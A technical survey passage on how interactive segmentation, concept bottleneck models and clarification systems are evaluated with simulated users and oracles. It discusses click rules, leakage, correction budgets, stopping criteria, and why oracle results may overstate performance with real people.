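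Training can make the problem worse. Sofiiuk, Petrov and Konushin, who developed RITM, found that networks trained on centre clicks overfit to the click count, did worse in practice and behaved erratically when a user clicked near an edge. The researchers therefore drew their training clicks at random from a wider area around the centre of each error.

*RClicks* replaced the assumption with data on a much larger scale. Antonov and colleagues collected 475,544 clicks from people on computers and phones through the crowdsourcing platform Toloka. A worker saw the whole picture for 1.5 seconds, the target object alone on a grey background for 2 seconds, and the whole picture again for 1.5 seconds, and could then click once. The researchers threw out a worker's clicks if fewer than seven in a batch of ten hit the object.

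They chose the grey background after comparing five ways of showing people the target. A written description gives no hint about where to click, but it is often ambiguous. A black-and-white silhouette seemed to draw clicks towards the geometric centre, which would have made the centre-click rule look better than it is. Of the four visual displays, the cut-out object produced clicks most like those people made from a description.

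The clicks include 185,349 first clicks and 290,195 corrections. To get the corrections, the researchers ran three existing methods on the first clicks, chose one imperfect outline for each image and asked people to click on an error in it. The study therefore shows where people click within an error already pointed out to them, but not whether they would have noticed that error or which error they would have chosen to fix.

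The researchers then trained a model to predict people's clicks. It takes the picture, the true outline and the mislabelled region, and estimates how likely a person is to click on each pixel. A statistical test on images not used in training found no significant difference between predicted and real clicks in 55% of cases, compared with 14% for a simpler model that favours points far from the edge.

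To score a segmentation method, Antonov and colleagues sort the possible clicks from least to most likely and divide them into ten groups of equal total probability. They run the usual 20-click test once with each group and average the results. These are the scores of six methods on the 345 DAVIS frames, with a target of 90%:

| Method | Mean, centre clicks | Mean, realistic clicks | Failures, centre clicks | Failures, realistic clicks |
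|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR-ICL | 4.24 | 4.53 | 35 | 41.1 |
| SAM 2 (largest version) | 4.30 | 4.39 | 50 | 50.0 |
| SimpleClick (largest version) | 4.78 | 5.00 | 44 | 48.6 |
| SAM (largest version) | 5.32 | 5.42 | 55 | 55.7 |
| RITM (largest version) | 5.34 | 5.90 | 51 | 52.5 |
| CDNet (smaller training set) | 6.89 | 7.87 | 62 | 77.6 |

All six models need more clicks when the clicks are realistic, but the increase is much larger for some than for others. SAM and RITM need almost the same number of centre clicks, but differ by half a click when the clicks are realistic. CFR-ICL loses its narrow lead to SAM 2 with realistic clicks, although it still fails on fewer frames. A centre-click test can therefore rank the wrong model first when scores are close.

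Antonov and colleagues conclude that the centre-click rule underestimates the work by 5% to 29%. They calculate the percentage increase for each image and then average, so going from one click to two on an easy image counts as a 100% increase. The total number of clicks rises by less. In the 29% case, a small version of SimpleClick, the mean rises 18%, from 4.66 to 5.49 clicks. For SAM on the everyday photographs, the mean is 5.14 under both rules, yet the reported increase is nearly 8%. The means are therefore more suitable for planning a click budget for a whole collection.

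The cap also makes the difference look smaller. SAM 2 fails on 50 DAVIS frames under either rule, and those frames add 1,000 clicks to both totals. Its overall mean therefore rises by only 2%, while its mean on the frames it solves rises by about 6%, from 1.64 clicks to 1.74.

More fundamentally, real clicks can test a new method only in the first round. Everyone starts from the same blank outline, so a recorded first click is a fair input for any method. A recorded correction responds to one particular method's error, which another method might not make. Beyond the first click, the scores for realistic clicks therefore come from the prediction model, which is itself a simulation. The recorded clicks also came from crowd workers looking at ordinary photographs, and the researchers warn that clicks on medical or satellite images may follow different patterns.

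### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations still mostly simulate clicks at the centre of an error. *U-CFR* (2026) describes counting the clicks needed to reach 85% and 90% overlap as the standard way to compare methods. *FocalClick-XL* (2025) extends the test to scribbles by having the program draw a line along the middle of the largest error. It reports the mean number of scribbles needed and the failures to reach the target within 20 scribbles.

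The exact rule for placing clicks varies from paper to paper. *UniPro* (2026) clicks at the centroid of the largest error region, and *RBA* (2026) at the centre of the thickest one. *MEOW* (2026), which works on three-dimensional medical scans, picks 32 random points in the wrongly labelled area and clicks on the one farthest from its edge. These differences can change which error gets corrected. A missed strip 100 pixels long and 3 wide has a larger area than a missed disc 16 pixels across, so a rule based on area clicks on the strip and a rule based on thickness clicks on the disc. Click counts from two papers are comparable only if the same rule produced them. All three rules use the geometry of the error rather than data on where people click, although *RClicks* made such data available two years earlier.

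Many researchers now report the overlap reached after a fixed number of clicks, instead of the number of clicks needed to reach a target overlap. *SAM 3* (2025) reports average overlap on 37 datasets of 66.1%, 81.3% and 85.1% after one, three and five clicks. Its predecessor, SAM 2.1, scores 66.4%, 80.3% and 84.3%, so it is slightly ahead after one click but behind after three and five. *NegROI* (2026), which segments objects in three-dimensional scenes, reports overlap at five budgets between one and ten clicks. Fixing the budget avoids counting failures as an arbitrary 20 clicks, but the average still doesn't show how many objects fell short of the target.

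*Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement across heterogeneous settings* (2026) uses a target of 80% average overlap and marks a method "never" if it misses the target. Its model, SonoBase, passes 80% after three corrections if the user starts by drawing a box around the object. If the user starts with a single point, the average peaks at about 79% and stays below the target even after seven corrections. The paper converts clicks into time by assuming 4 seconds for a box and 2 for each correction, so reaching the target from a box takes 10 seconds. The target applies to an average over datasets, not to each scan.

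A test that stops as soon as an object reaches the target can't detect a later click that makes the outline worse. In the same tests, when SAM 2 started from a box supplied by another program, the first correction lowered its average overlap from 73.1% to 66.6%, and the average didn't recover until the third correction.

Counting clicks one object at a time also misses some of the work when objects touch. Schön, Kienle and colleagues (2025), in *MMMS*, give the example of a user who outlines the grass and then the water beside it. If the water outline is slightly too large, it overwrites part of the grass, and the user has to go back and fix the grass outline. In their version of the test, the program keeps returning to the worst outline in the picture until the average overlap reaches the target, and the clicks from every visit count towards the total.

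## Simulated expert corrections at a fixed accuracy target

A doctor who doubts a diagnosis normally has to redo the case, because a diagnosis, unlike an outline, has no parts to correct with a click. *Concept bottleneck models*, the classifiers described earlier that derive a decision from simple features, avoid this. Their first stage predicts the features (the "concepts"), and their second stage predicts the label from those alone. If the first stage misses the streaks on a skin lesion, the doctor can change that one value and the second stage recalculates the label.

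### The original oracle experiment

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older design and measured how much corrections help. One task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. An oracle replaced the predicted features with the true values, in an order the researchers had fixed on separate data. Correcting two features cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

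Their other task was to identify 200 species of bird from features such as wing colour. Accuracy again rose substantially, but only after several corrections, partly because the oracle corrected features in random order. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the experiment assumes that people never misidentify a feature and that all birds of a species look alike.

Training the second stage on true features instead of the first stage's predictions made the x-ray model slightly less accurate without corrections, but more accurate once the oracle had corrected all ten features. When the second stage learned from predictions, it adapted to the first stage's errors, which corrections then removed. One model, trained mainly to get the label right, became slightly worse when it received the true values.

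### Adding a target and a budget

The 2020 experiment had no target accuracy. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, added one. Their system should decide as many cases as possible while keeping its selective accuracy at or above a target α:

maximise coverage, subject to selective accuracy ≥ α.

For a yes-or-no label and a 90% target, it works as follows:

1. The first stage gives each feature a probability *q* of being present.
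2. The system runs the second stage on every combination of features and averages the results, weighting each combination by its probability. The average therefore reflects any doubt about the features.
3. If the resulting probability of "yes" is above 90% or below 10%, the system decides the case. Otherwise it abstains.
4. A person checks selected features of the cases on which the system abstained. Each answer replaces *q* with 1 or 0, and the system recalculates.

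If the probabilities are calibrated, every case the system decides has at least a 90% chance of being right, so the system meets the target on average.

The budget should go to the checks most likely to change the result. Joren and colleagues score each possible check by

gain = *q*(1 − *q*)(*f*₁ − *f*₀)²,

where *f*₁ is the probability of "yes" if the feature turns out to be present and *f*₀ the probability if it turns out to be absent. The gain is the variance of the prediction after the check. It is high when the system is unsure about the feature and the feature matters to the label. Here is an invented lesion with a 62% probability of melanoma:

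| Feature | Probability that it is present | Melanoma probability if present | Melanoma probability if absent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaks | 50% | 88% | 36% | 0.068 |
| Irregular blood vessels | 20% | 94% | 54% | 0.026 |
| Dots | 95% | 63% | 43% | 0.002 |

The rule checks the streaks first. Checking the dots would help little, because the system already predicts them with fairly high confidence and they barely affect the diagnosis.

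The example also shows that the feature with the greatest gain can be the wrong choice when the budget is one check. Neither answer about the streaks moves the probability outside the 10% to 90% range, so the system would still abstain after that check, while checking the blood vessels would settle the case one time in five. The streaks may still be a good first check if more will follow.

The algorithm calculates the gain for every feature of every case on which the system abstained, picks the feature with the highest gain, and repeats until the budget runs out, so one case may get several checks and another none.

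Joren and colleagues tested the method on photographs of skin lesions and birds, using stored labels in place of an expert. The table shows coverage with a 20% confirmation budget. The plain model passes the predicted features to the second stage without averaging over the uncertainty in them.

| Task and target | Plain model, no checks | Safeguard, no checks | Plain model, random checks | Safeguard, chosen checks |
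|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 95% | 0% | 4% | 9% | 53% |
| Melanoma, 90% | 0% | 14% | 9% | 73% |
| Flycatchers, 95% | 27% | 0% | 46% | 85% |
| Skin cancer, 95% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The 20% budget must be a share of the features, not the images. Coverage for melanoma at the 95% accuracy target rises by 49 percentage points, but the system can only settle an image that someone has checked, so checking 20% of the images could add at most 20 points. With 17 features per image, a 20% budget is about three checks per image.

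The last two columns differ in two ways, because the safeguard both averages over uncertainty and chooses which checks to make. On flycatchers, choosing the checks rather than making them at random raises the safeguard's coverage from 63.5% to 85%.

These gains are large but come from little data. The melanoma figures are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests a test set of about 70 images. The targets are also nominal. They set the confidence threshold, and the system meets them only if its probabilities are calibrated. The skin cancer row shows that the method can fail completely at a strict target.

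### Choosing checks and reusing the answers

A poor rule for choosing which features to check can do worse than random choice. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) ranked features with a set of small decision trees that imitated the model's second stage. On news articles and restaurant reviews that a model had misclassified, this ranking corrected the predictions in fewer rounds of checks than random choice, while a ranking from a linear model did worse than random. In one review, the model had overweighted a feature called "customer expectations", which the text didn't mention. Only the tree ranking identified it, and one round of checks corrected the prediction. The test used only misclassified texts, so the results leave out the checks that people would make on correct predictions.

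Corrections can also be reused on later cases. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) store each correction with the model's internal representation of the input. When a new input is similar enough, their system applies the stored correction without asking anyone. On altered bird photographs, this raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%. On the images where the system reused a correction, accuracy rose from 5% to 89%. Retraining the model on the corrections gave higher overall accuracy, 74.7%, but takes more computation.

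For such a system, the number of interactions per case depends on how many similar cases came before, so a budget measured on the first hundred cases may be too high for the next thousand.

### Sudoku boards at a 99% target

Checks take up people's time even when they settle nothing. Skirzyński and colleagues include this in a measure called *WorkSaved*:

WorkSaved = coverage − average share of features checked per case.

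The task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. A board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. These 27 constraints are the features. A board that the system decides after three checks contributes 1 − 3/27, or 0.89. A board that it hands over without any checks contributes 0.

The researchers generated 1,000 images of boards with handwritten digits, half of them valid, and split them into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They set the abstention threshold on the validation boards so that selective accuracy reached 99%, then let an oracle check features on the boards that the system deferred, meaning those on which it abstained. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. These are the results for the standard concept bottleneck model on legible boards, with standard errors:

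| Checks allowed per deferred board | Coverage | WorkSaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% ± 5.9 | 79.8% ± 5.9 |
| Up to 1 | 81.8% ± 6.0 | 81.0% ± 6.2 |
| Up to 3 | 84.0% ± 6.0 | 81.9% ± 6.6 |
| All 27 | 88.5% ± 6.0 | 74.5% ± 11.9 |

Going from three checks to all 27 raises coverage by 4.5 points, but the share of features checked rises from about 2% to 14%, so WorkSaved falls.

The extra checks achieve little because of how the second stage combines the features. A single broken constraint makes a board invalid, but the second stage, which had to learn the rule from examples, learned to add up evidence from all 27 features instead. Every invalid board in this test breaks at least two constraints. If a board breaks exactly two, the other 25 features count as evidence that it is valid, and the model gives it an 89% probability of being valid. This is too uncertain for a 99% target, so the model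 abstains even though every feature is now correct. About 42% of the deferred boards stayed deferred after a full check.

A different second stage can avoid the problem. The concept embedding model, another design tested, represents each feature with a list of learned numbers instead of a single value. Its predictions were more confident on boards with few broken constraints, and only 12% of its deferred boards stayed deferred. Its WorkSaved rose from 80.5% with three checks to 86.1% with all of them.

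The fall for the standard model also depends on how WorkSaved scores a board that the system defers after a person has checked it in full. Such a board contributes −1, as if the person had to do the whole job again. But anyone who has checked all 27 constraints already knows whether the board is valid. If the checks on deferred boards counted towards the review, three checks would save about 84% of the work and a full check about 86%, so the fall would disappear. Counting the work twice makes more sense for melanoma, where a doctor who has confirmed every feature may still have to think about the diagnosis.

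The fall is also statistically uncertain. A standard error of 11.9 points over ten seeds means the standard deviation across individual runs was about 38 points. One likely reason is that 99% is a very strict target for 200 validation boards. If the system decides 160 of them, it can make only one mistake and still meet the target, so a single board can move the threshold a long way. The small rise from no checks to three was not statistically significant for the standard model either, although it was for two of the other designs.

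The fall appears only under some conditions. At a 95% target, the standard model's WorkSaved was 97.3% with three checks and 97.6% with all of them. On boards with hard-to-read digits, at the 99% target, it was 66.6% both with three checks and with all of them, and peaked at eight. The best budget therefore has to be chosen using data from the task at hand. In this experiment, choosing it on the validation boards gave a WorkSaved only about half a percentage point below that of the best choice on the test boards.

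Legibility mattered more than the number of checks. On hard-to-read boards, feature prediction accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 92.3%. But each board depends on 27 features, so the share of boards with at least one wrong feature rose from 25% to 59%. Coverage without checks dropped from 79.8% to 58.8%.

For comparison, an ordinary neural network that judged each board in one step could decide only 2.6% of legible boards at the 99% target. Skirzyński and colleagues expect the same pattern in tasks such as checking forms, where a valid document must also meet many conditions, but warn that the savings on real data may be smaller.

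### An expert who makes mistakes

The Sudoku checks were always right, but in a second task, Skirzyński and colleagues compared perfect corrections with imperfect ones. The system sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents, using features such as the shape of the head and whether the robot has knees. It has to classify every robot, so the measure is plain accuracy.

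Three answerers supplied the corrections. One was an oracle, one was a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every feature, and one was a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which looked at a sharper picture of the robot and also got about 80% of the features right. The system requested corrections only for robots whose predicted type they seemed likely to change. With the features that truly determine the type, the standard model scored as follows:

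| Answerer | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The standard errors are half a point or less. With the oracle, one correction brings nearly all the benefit. With the simulated expert, accuracy peaks at one correction and then declines, so the system meets an 88% target with one correction per robot but not with three.

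The likely reason is that the first correction usually goes to a feature the system detects poorly. The pictures are so small that the system detects knees no better than chance, so an expert who is right 80% of the time is much more accurate. Later corrections often replace predictions that were already more than 80% accurate. As in the referral arithmetic, asking about a feature helps only where the expert is more reliable than the system.

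The language model was about as accurate as the expert on average, but its answers helped much less. Over this set of features and a second, less complete set, the expert's answers recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's recovered 11%. On the true features alone, the language model's answers lowered accuracy slightly.

The language model's answers about knees account for the difference. They were right only half the time, and knees needed correcting more often than any other feature. When the researchers replaced only these answers with the expert's, accuracy after one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. When they replaced the expert's answers about knees with the language model's, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.0%. An answerer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many corrections a system will need.

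The second set of features leaves out the general shape of the feet, pointy or flat, and instead lists the six specific kinds of foot in the training pictures. In the test, 40% of robots had kinds of foot that the system had never seen. Even after an oracle corrected every feature, the standard model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, against 92% of the others. Its overall accuracy was about 86%, below the 88% of an ordinary neural network with no named features. Correcting features cannot bring the model to a higher target, because none of them records whether an unfamiliar foot is pointy or flat.

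A model with higher starting accuracy can also benefit less from corrections. When the researchers stopped the second stage from using knees, the model became more accurate without corrections, because it no longer relied on a feature it couldn't detect. But correcting every feature then improved it by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original model, which ended up more accurate. A developer who compared the two models only without corrections would choose the wrong one for use with an expert.

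### When correct answers lower accuracy

People rarely have time to label every feature in thousands of training images, so developers often have another model do it. Skirzyński and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. They compared CLIP's labels with accurate labels for the robots and with human labels for two sets of real photographs. The corrections always supplied the true or human-labelled values.

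| Task and source of the training labels | No corrections | Up to 1 correction | All features corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, true labels | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Robots, CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Skin lesions, clinicians | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions, CLIP | 69.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| Birds, human annotators | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds, CLIP | 84.8% | 83.6% | 44.5% |

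With CLIP's labels, correct answers made all three systems worse. The robot classifier ended up little better than a coin toss. (The bird results come from a single run on 25 species, so their exact size means less than their direction.)

The cause is *leakage*, meaning that a predicted feature carries information other than the property it is named for. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a photograph shows a man. Its feature "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, because the team helped the model predict the label. If someone corrects "young" to match the person's actual age, the model loses the information about the team.

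Leakage can occur because the first stage gives each feature a score, such as 0.31 or 0.35, and the second stage can learn to use small differences between scores that are unrelated to the feature's meaning. A correction replaces the score with a standard high or low value, which erases those differences.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested this explanation by "correcting" each model with its own answers. If a model's score meant that a robot probably had antennae, they set the feature to "present". This changed no answers and removed only the finer detail of the score. For the standard model trained on CLIP's labels, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 points when the corrections used the true answers. Most of the harm therefore came from overwriting the scores. The same test did not change the accuracy of the standard model trained on true labels.

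*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage directly, as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the maximum achievable from the true features. Any excess must come from information that the features shouldn't contain. But this measure misses leakage in a model whose accuracy stays below that maximum.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the feature labels among the training images, so that they no longer match, and retrains each model. If a model relies on what the features mean, its accuracy should drop to chance. Two of the four designs tested dropped to chance or close to it, but one trained without human feature labels stayed almost as accurate as before. That model became much less accurate when the researchers set all its features to their true values.

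Leakage also changes the shape of the budget-accuracy curve. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) plotted accuracy against the number of feature groups that an oracle had corrected. Models whose two stages were trained together, with scores passed between them, showed a pronounced dip in accuracy partway through, when they received a mixture of corrected values and leaky scores. An evaluator who measured only the two ends of the curve would miss the dip, but a person with time for only a few corrections would get that lower accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues reduced leakage by adding a training penalty for storing unnecessary information about the image in the features, and accuracy then rose steadily with each group corrected.

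Corrections can raise overall accuracy while making some correct predictions wrong. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), corrections raised accuracy on bird photographs from 76.5% to 83.2%. They fixed 61% of the errors but made 10% of the correct predictions wrong, introducing about one new error for every two they fixed. An expert's review therefore doesn't guarantee that the prediction for a given case is correct.

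The test with the model's own answers needs no expert, so developers can repeat it before they pay for any expert time. A fall in accuracy is a warning but doesn't prove that corrections will hurt. With the true robot features, the concept embedding model lost 16.4 points on the affected robots when it received its own answers and gained 18.0 with the right ones. Developers still need some cases with accurate feature labels to find out whether expert answers do more good than harm.

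## What simulations with a perfect corrector show and do not show

The oracles in these experiments usually do more than reply. They may also find the error, choose the correction and end the session once the result is good enough. When the oracle does these jobs, the system's score doesn't measure whether the system could do them itself.

### Five abilities

A system needs five abilities to succeed with help. The assistant that counts quick pit stops has to:

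1. notice a problem, namely that the request gives no threshold for "quick"
2. choose what to ask, which here means asking for the threshold
3. be understood, by wording the question so that the user can answer it
4. use the reply, by putting the user's 22 seconds into the query
5. know when to stop, by returning the count once it has what it needs.

The table shows who supplies each ability in five common designs. A dash means that the system asks no question.

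| Design | Noticing | Choosing | Being understood | Using the reply | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program clicks on the largest error in an outline | oracle | oracle | – | system | oracle |
| An oracle corrects features in a fixed order | oracle | oracle | – | system | oracle |
| An oracle tells the system whether its answer is wrong | oracle | oracle | – | system | oracle |
| The system offers parts of a database query for approval | oracle | system | oracle | system | oracle |
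| The system picks doubtful features for an oracle to check | system | system | oracle | system | system |

An oracle that picks the error to fix therefore tests only how well the system uses replies. The last two designs also test how well it chooses questions, but the oracle understands any question, however unclear.

A simulated user with access to the right answer can still require the system to choose its questions well. *ABISS* (2026), which tests systems that translate questions into database queries, uses a simulated user that draws on the stored query but is strict in the same way as the one Deng and colleagues needed.

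Whether people will understand a clarification request is harder to simulate. *IQA* (Zafar, Dubey and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that asks people to approve parts of a database query, such as whether "runs" refers to an operating system. It compares two rules for choosing which part to ask about: information gain alone, and information gain multiplied by a score for how easily people would understand the request. The two rules needed equally many interactions with an oracle, and about equally many with 15 postgraduate computer scientists. With the computer scientists, however, 72.2% of questions ended in the stored query under the rule that included readability, against 62.0% under the other. The simulation could not show this difference because an oracle's answers don't depend on how readable a request is.

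### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 cases. It asks for clarification on 25 cases, including 16 of its 20 errors. A perfect answerer corrects those 16 and confirms the other nine, so accuracy rises to 96%. If an oracle chooses the cases instead and picks only errors, 16 corrections give the same 96%.

Now suppose the answerer is right 90% of the time on every kind of case, and the system accepts wrong replies. On average, the answerer corrects 14.4 of the 16 errors and changes 0.9 of the nine right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy is 80 + 14.4 − 0.9, or 93.5%.

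| Who picks the cases | Answerer | Interactions | Accuracy | Points gained per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | always right | 25 | 96% | 0.64 |
| Oracle | always right | 16 | 96% | 1.00 |
| System | right 90% of the time | 25 | 93.5% | 0.54 |
| Oracle | right 90% of the time | 16 | 94.4% | 0.90 |

Adding mistakes to the replies doesn't make the simulation realistic if the oracle still picks out the wrong answers. The answerer then never sees a right answer and so cannot change one to a wrong answer, which is why the last row is 0.9 points higher than the row before it.

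The difference in interactions grows with the target. To reach 98%, an oracle that picks errors needs two more corrections. The system has four errors left among the 75 cases it did not ask about. If it can't identify them, it needs about 38 more questions to find two.

### What a correction returns and what it costs

The last column of the table is the *return per correction*. Koops, Micchi and colleagues (2023), in *SERENADE*, calculated it for a program that labels chords in recorded songs by dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of labels that an oracle supplied. If a correction changes only its own label, the return lies between 0, when every label checked was already right, and 1, when every one was wrong.

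Their program also uses each correction to revise other labels, so the return can exceed 1. When an oracle corrected 10% of the wrong labels, the return averaged 1.18, so 100 corrections fixed 118 labels. In a more realistic test, the oracle supplied a label wherever the program's confidence fell below a threshold. The return then exceeded 1 only for thresholds between about 0.2 and 0.35. At higher thresholds, too many of the program's requests were for labels it already had right.

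A high return does not necessarily mean little work. Koops and colleagues counted labels separately for each slice of music, about 46 milliseconds long. Supplying the keynote for a whole excerpt therefore used a sixth of all possible labels, although a musician could name it just once. They acknowledge that this count may not reflect human effort.

Time is a better measure of effort than the number of words corrected. In *Transcribing Against Time*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2017) present software that chooses which stretches of an automatic transcript a person should correct within a time limit. Its initial estimate is two seconds to switch to a new stretch and one second per word. By that estimate, correcting ten separate words takes 30 seconds, while correcting a single ten-word stretch takes 12.

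The software then learns each person's speed and updates its choice of stretches. The researchers first tested this in a simulation based on one real transcriber's speed, assuming every correction was right. In 100 minutes, the simulated transcriber removed 1,655 errors with updates and 1,328 without, a gain of 25%. They then gave 12 people 20 minutes for each of four talks. The average gain was 15%, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). Between 29% and 85% of each person's edits improved the transcript. Human error may explain only part of the drop from 25% to 15%, since the shorter sessions also gave the software less time to learn.

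Human error can also limit accuracy. In *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence*, Rohe, Margreiter and Mörtl (2025) used a classifier to decide whether roadside gaps were parking spaces, and sent doubtful gaps to an engineer. On 304 gaps, the average F1 score was 79.2% without review and 90% with 7.7 minutes of review. It reached 100% at about 23.7 minutes, which is the time needed to label all 304 gaps by hand at their rate of 4.67 seconds per gap. The score is perfect only because human labels serve as the truth.

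Rohe and colleagues call the 100% figure purely theoretical. They set a realistic ceiling of 96.9%, based on five labelling errors in their first evaluation, and say the tool can match it with over 40% less human work. That saving is probably optimistic, because the curve leading up to the ceiling still treats every reviewed label as correct, even though the ceiling itself allows for engineers' mistakes.

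### The stopping problem

Like the click tests, many simulations end as soon as the stored answer shows that the result meets the target. A deployed system has no stored answer, so the user or the system must judge whether the result is good enough. Stopping too early leaves the result short of the target, while stopping too late wastes interactions and may make a good result worse.

The stopping signal can raise accuracy even if the system learns nothing else. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a system that never repeats an answer will be right by its fourth attempt if an oracle stops it when it reaches the correct answer. Without the oracle, it would have four answers and no way to tell which to keep.

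Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models feedback on wrong answers and let them retry up to ten times, stopping at the first right answer. The researchers point out that accuracy can never fall in this design, because a model never gets the chance to change a right answer. They also checked whether models were trying each option in turn, and found that the models often stuck to the same one or two.

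Zafar and colleagues measured interactions both with and without an oracle to end the session. Their oracle stopped as soon as the stored query ranked first, after 1.9 to 2.0 interactions on average. People needed 3.6 to 3.8, because they did not always confirm the right query when it appeared. (The two tests used different sets of questions, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.)

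A stored answer can also make a simulation run too long. In that study, 43.4% of the differences between the queries people confirmed and the stored queries were synonymous relations, such as two database names for a club's home stadium. In those cases, the user had what they wanted, but the oracle would have continued the interaction.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* compares both ways of ending a session. Either the assistant's first answer is final, or a simulated user who knows the intended meaning accepts or corrects it. With a small Llama model, the paper's own method needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct it than when its first answer was final, while the other methods needed more. The number of interactions therefore depends on who ends the session as well as on the rule for when to ask. The simulated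 user's judgement was also imperfect, since human annotators agreed with its decision to accept or reject an answer in only 72 of 89 cases.

### What an oracle can isolate

Researchers have good reasons to use oracles despite these problems. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, describe live human annotation as too laborious and expensive for academic research. (Active learning means choosing which training examples a person should label.) *Active Few-Shot Learning with FASL* (2022) defends simulation as a scalable and reproducible way to compare many methods, but warns that some methods select harder examples, which people label more slowly and less accurately. An oracle gives every method the same replies, so differences in patience or skill between users can't affect the comparison.

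An oracle can also isolate one ability by supplying the others. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) used a method called *oracle-guided revision*. Five language models answered 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning. An oracle then told each model whether its answer was right, without revealing the correct option, and the model could revise its answer. The model still had to find a better answer, but it didn't have to notice the error itself.

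The signal raised accuracy by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 for GPT-4o, compared with letting the models reconsider unaided. Part of the gain came from leaving right answers alone, since models told they were right kept 97% to 99.9% of those answers. Llama 3.1, for example, scored 77.6% at first, 75.7% after reconsidering unaided and 81.6% with the signal. About a third of its 5.9-point gain therefore only offset the accuracy lost by reconsidering unaided.

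The models were much worse at repairing wrong answers. Guessing among the three remaining options would repair 33.3% of them. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, GPT-4o 33.4%, and Mistral Large and Llama about 17%. In the 100-case example, a model told only that its answer is wrong would repair six or seven of the 16 errors at DeepSeek-R1's rate and fewer than three at Llama's. An oracle that is always right can therefore still give too little information for a model to reach a target.

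These models are now old. Tao and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 only without the oracle's verdict, and both became slightly less accurate when they reconsidered their answers. These results do not show how well a current model would use the verdict.

More detailed replies help, but some models still fail to use them. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, and had it write feedback that did not reveal the final answer to the model being tested. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% accuracy with this feedback, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that it was wrong. Every model's accuracy still levelled off below what it could have reached by using all the feedback. Jiang and colleagues classified the remaining errors of two Claude 3.7 models and attributed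 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to resistance to clear and accurate feedback.

A test of this kind can rule out a design before developers recruit anyone. If a system misses the target with near-perfect feedback and ten retries, neither better questions nor more patient users giving the same kind of feedback will be enough. Success is much weaker evidence, because the system may lack one or more of the abilities the oracle supplied.

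Measuring how well a model uses replies also requires a comparison without them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well models improved flawed responses with and without feedback on what was wrong. On naturalistic data, a large model resolved 89% of the issues with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it. Feedback added 19 points for the large model, which could resolve most of the issues on its own.

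### When the result is an upper bound

Because real people make mistakes, it is tempting to treat accuracy with an oracle as an upper bound on accuracy with people. A standard result in decision theory gives this claim some support. Let *U*(*a*) be the expected value of action *a* before a reply and *U*(*a* | reply) its expected value afterwards. Then, averaging over the possible replies,

E[max *U*(*a* | reply)] ≥ max *U*(*a*),

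where each maximum is over the same set of actions. The system can always ignore the reply and do what it would have done anyway, so on average the reply cannot hurt.

Suppose an instruction has two possible meanings. The system's own guess is right 60% of the time, and a person's reply to a clarifying question is right 55% of the time, whichever meaning is correct. An ideal system ignores the reply and is right 60% of the time, while a system that always follows the reply is right 55% of the time. If the reply comes from an oracle, which always gives the correct meaning, both systems are right 100% of the time.

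By the same reasoning, an oracle gives an upper bound if a person's replies are the oracle's replies with some errors added. An ideal system could add those errors itself, so it can do at least as well with the oracle as with the person. The bound applies to the best possible use of the replies. A real system might not weigh them correctly or choose the best action, and the features that leaked information showed that correct replies can even lower accuracy. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* adds the condition that the same candidate actions must be available before and after the reply. A language model that writes a new answer each time may not meet this condition.

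Even for an ideal system, the claim fails if people provide something the oracle does not. A person may explain the mistake when the oracle would only return "wrong". They may also choose a more useful correction, as happened with the clicks that beat the simulated centre clicks. If they accept a valid answer that differs from the stored one, the simulation underestimates how often users get what they want.

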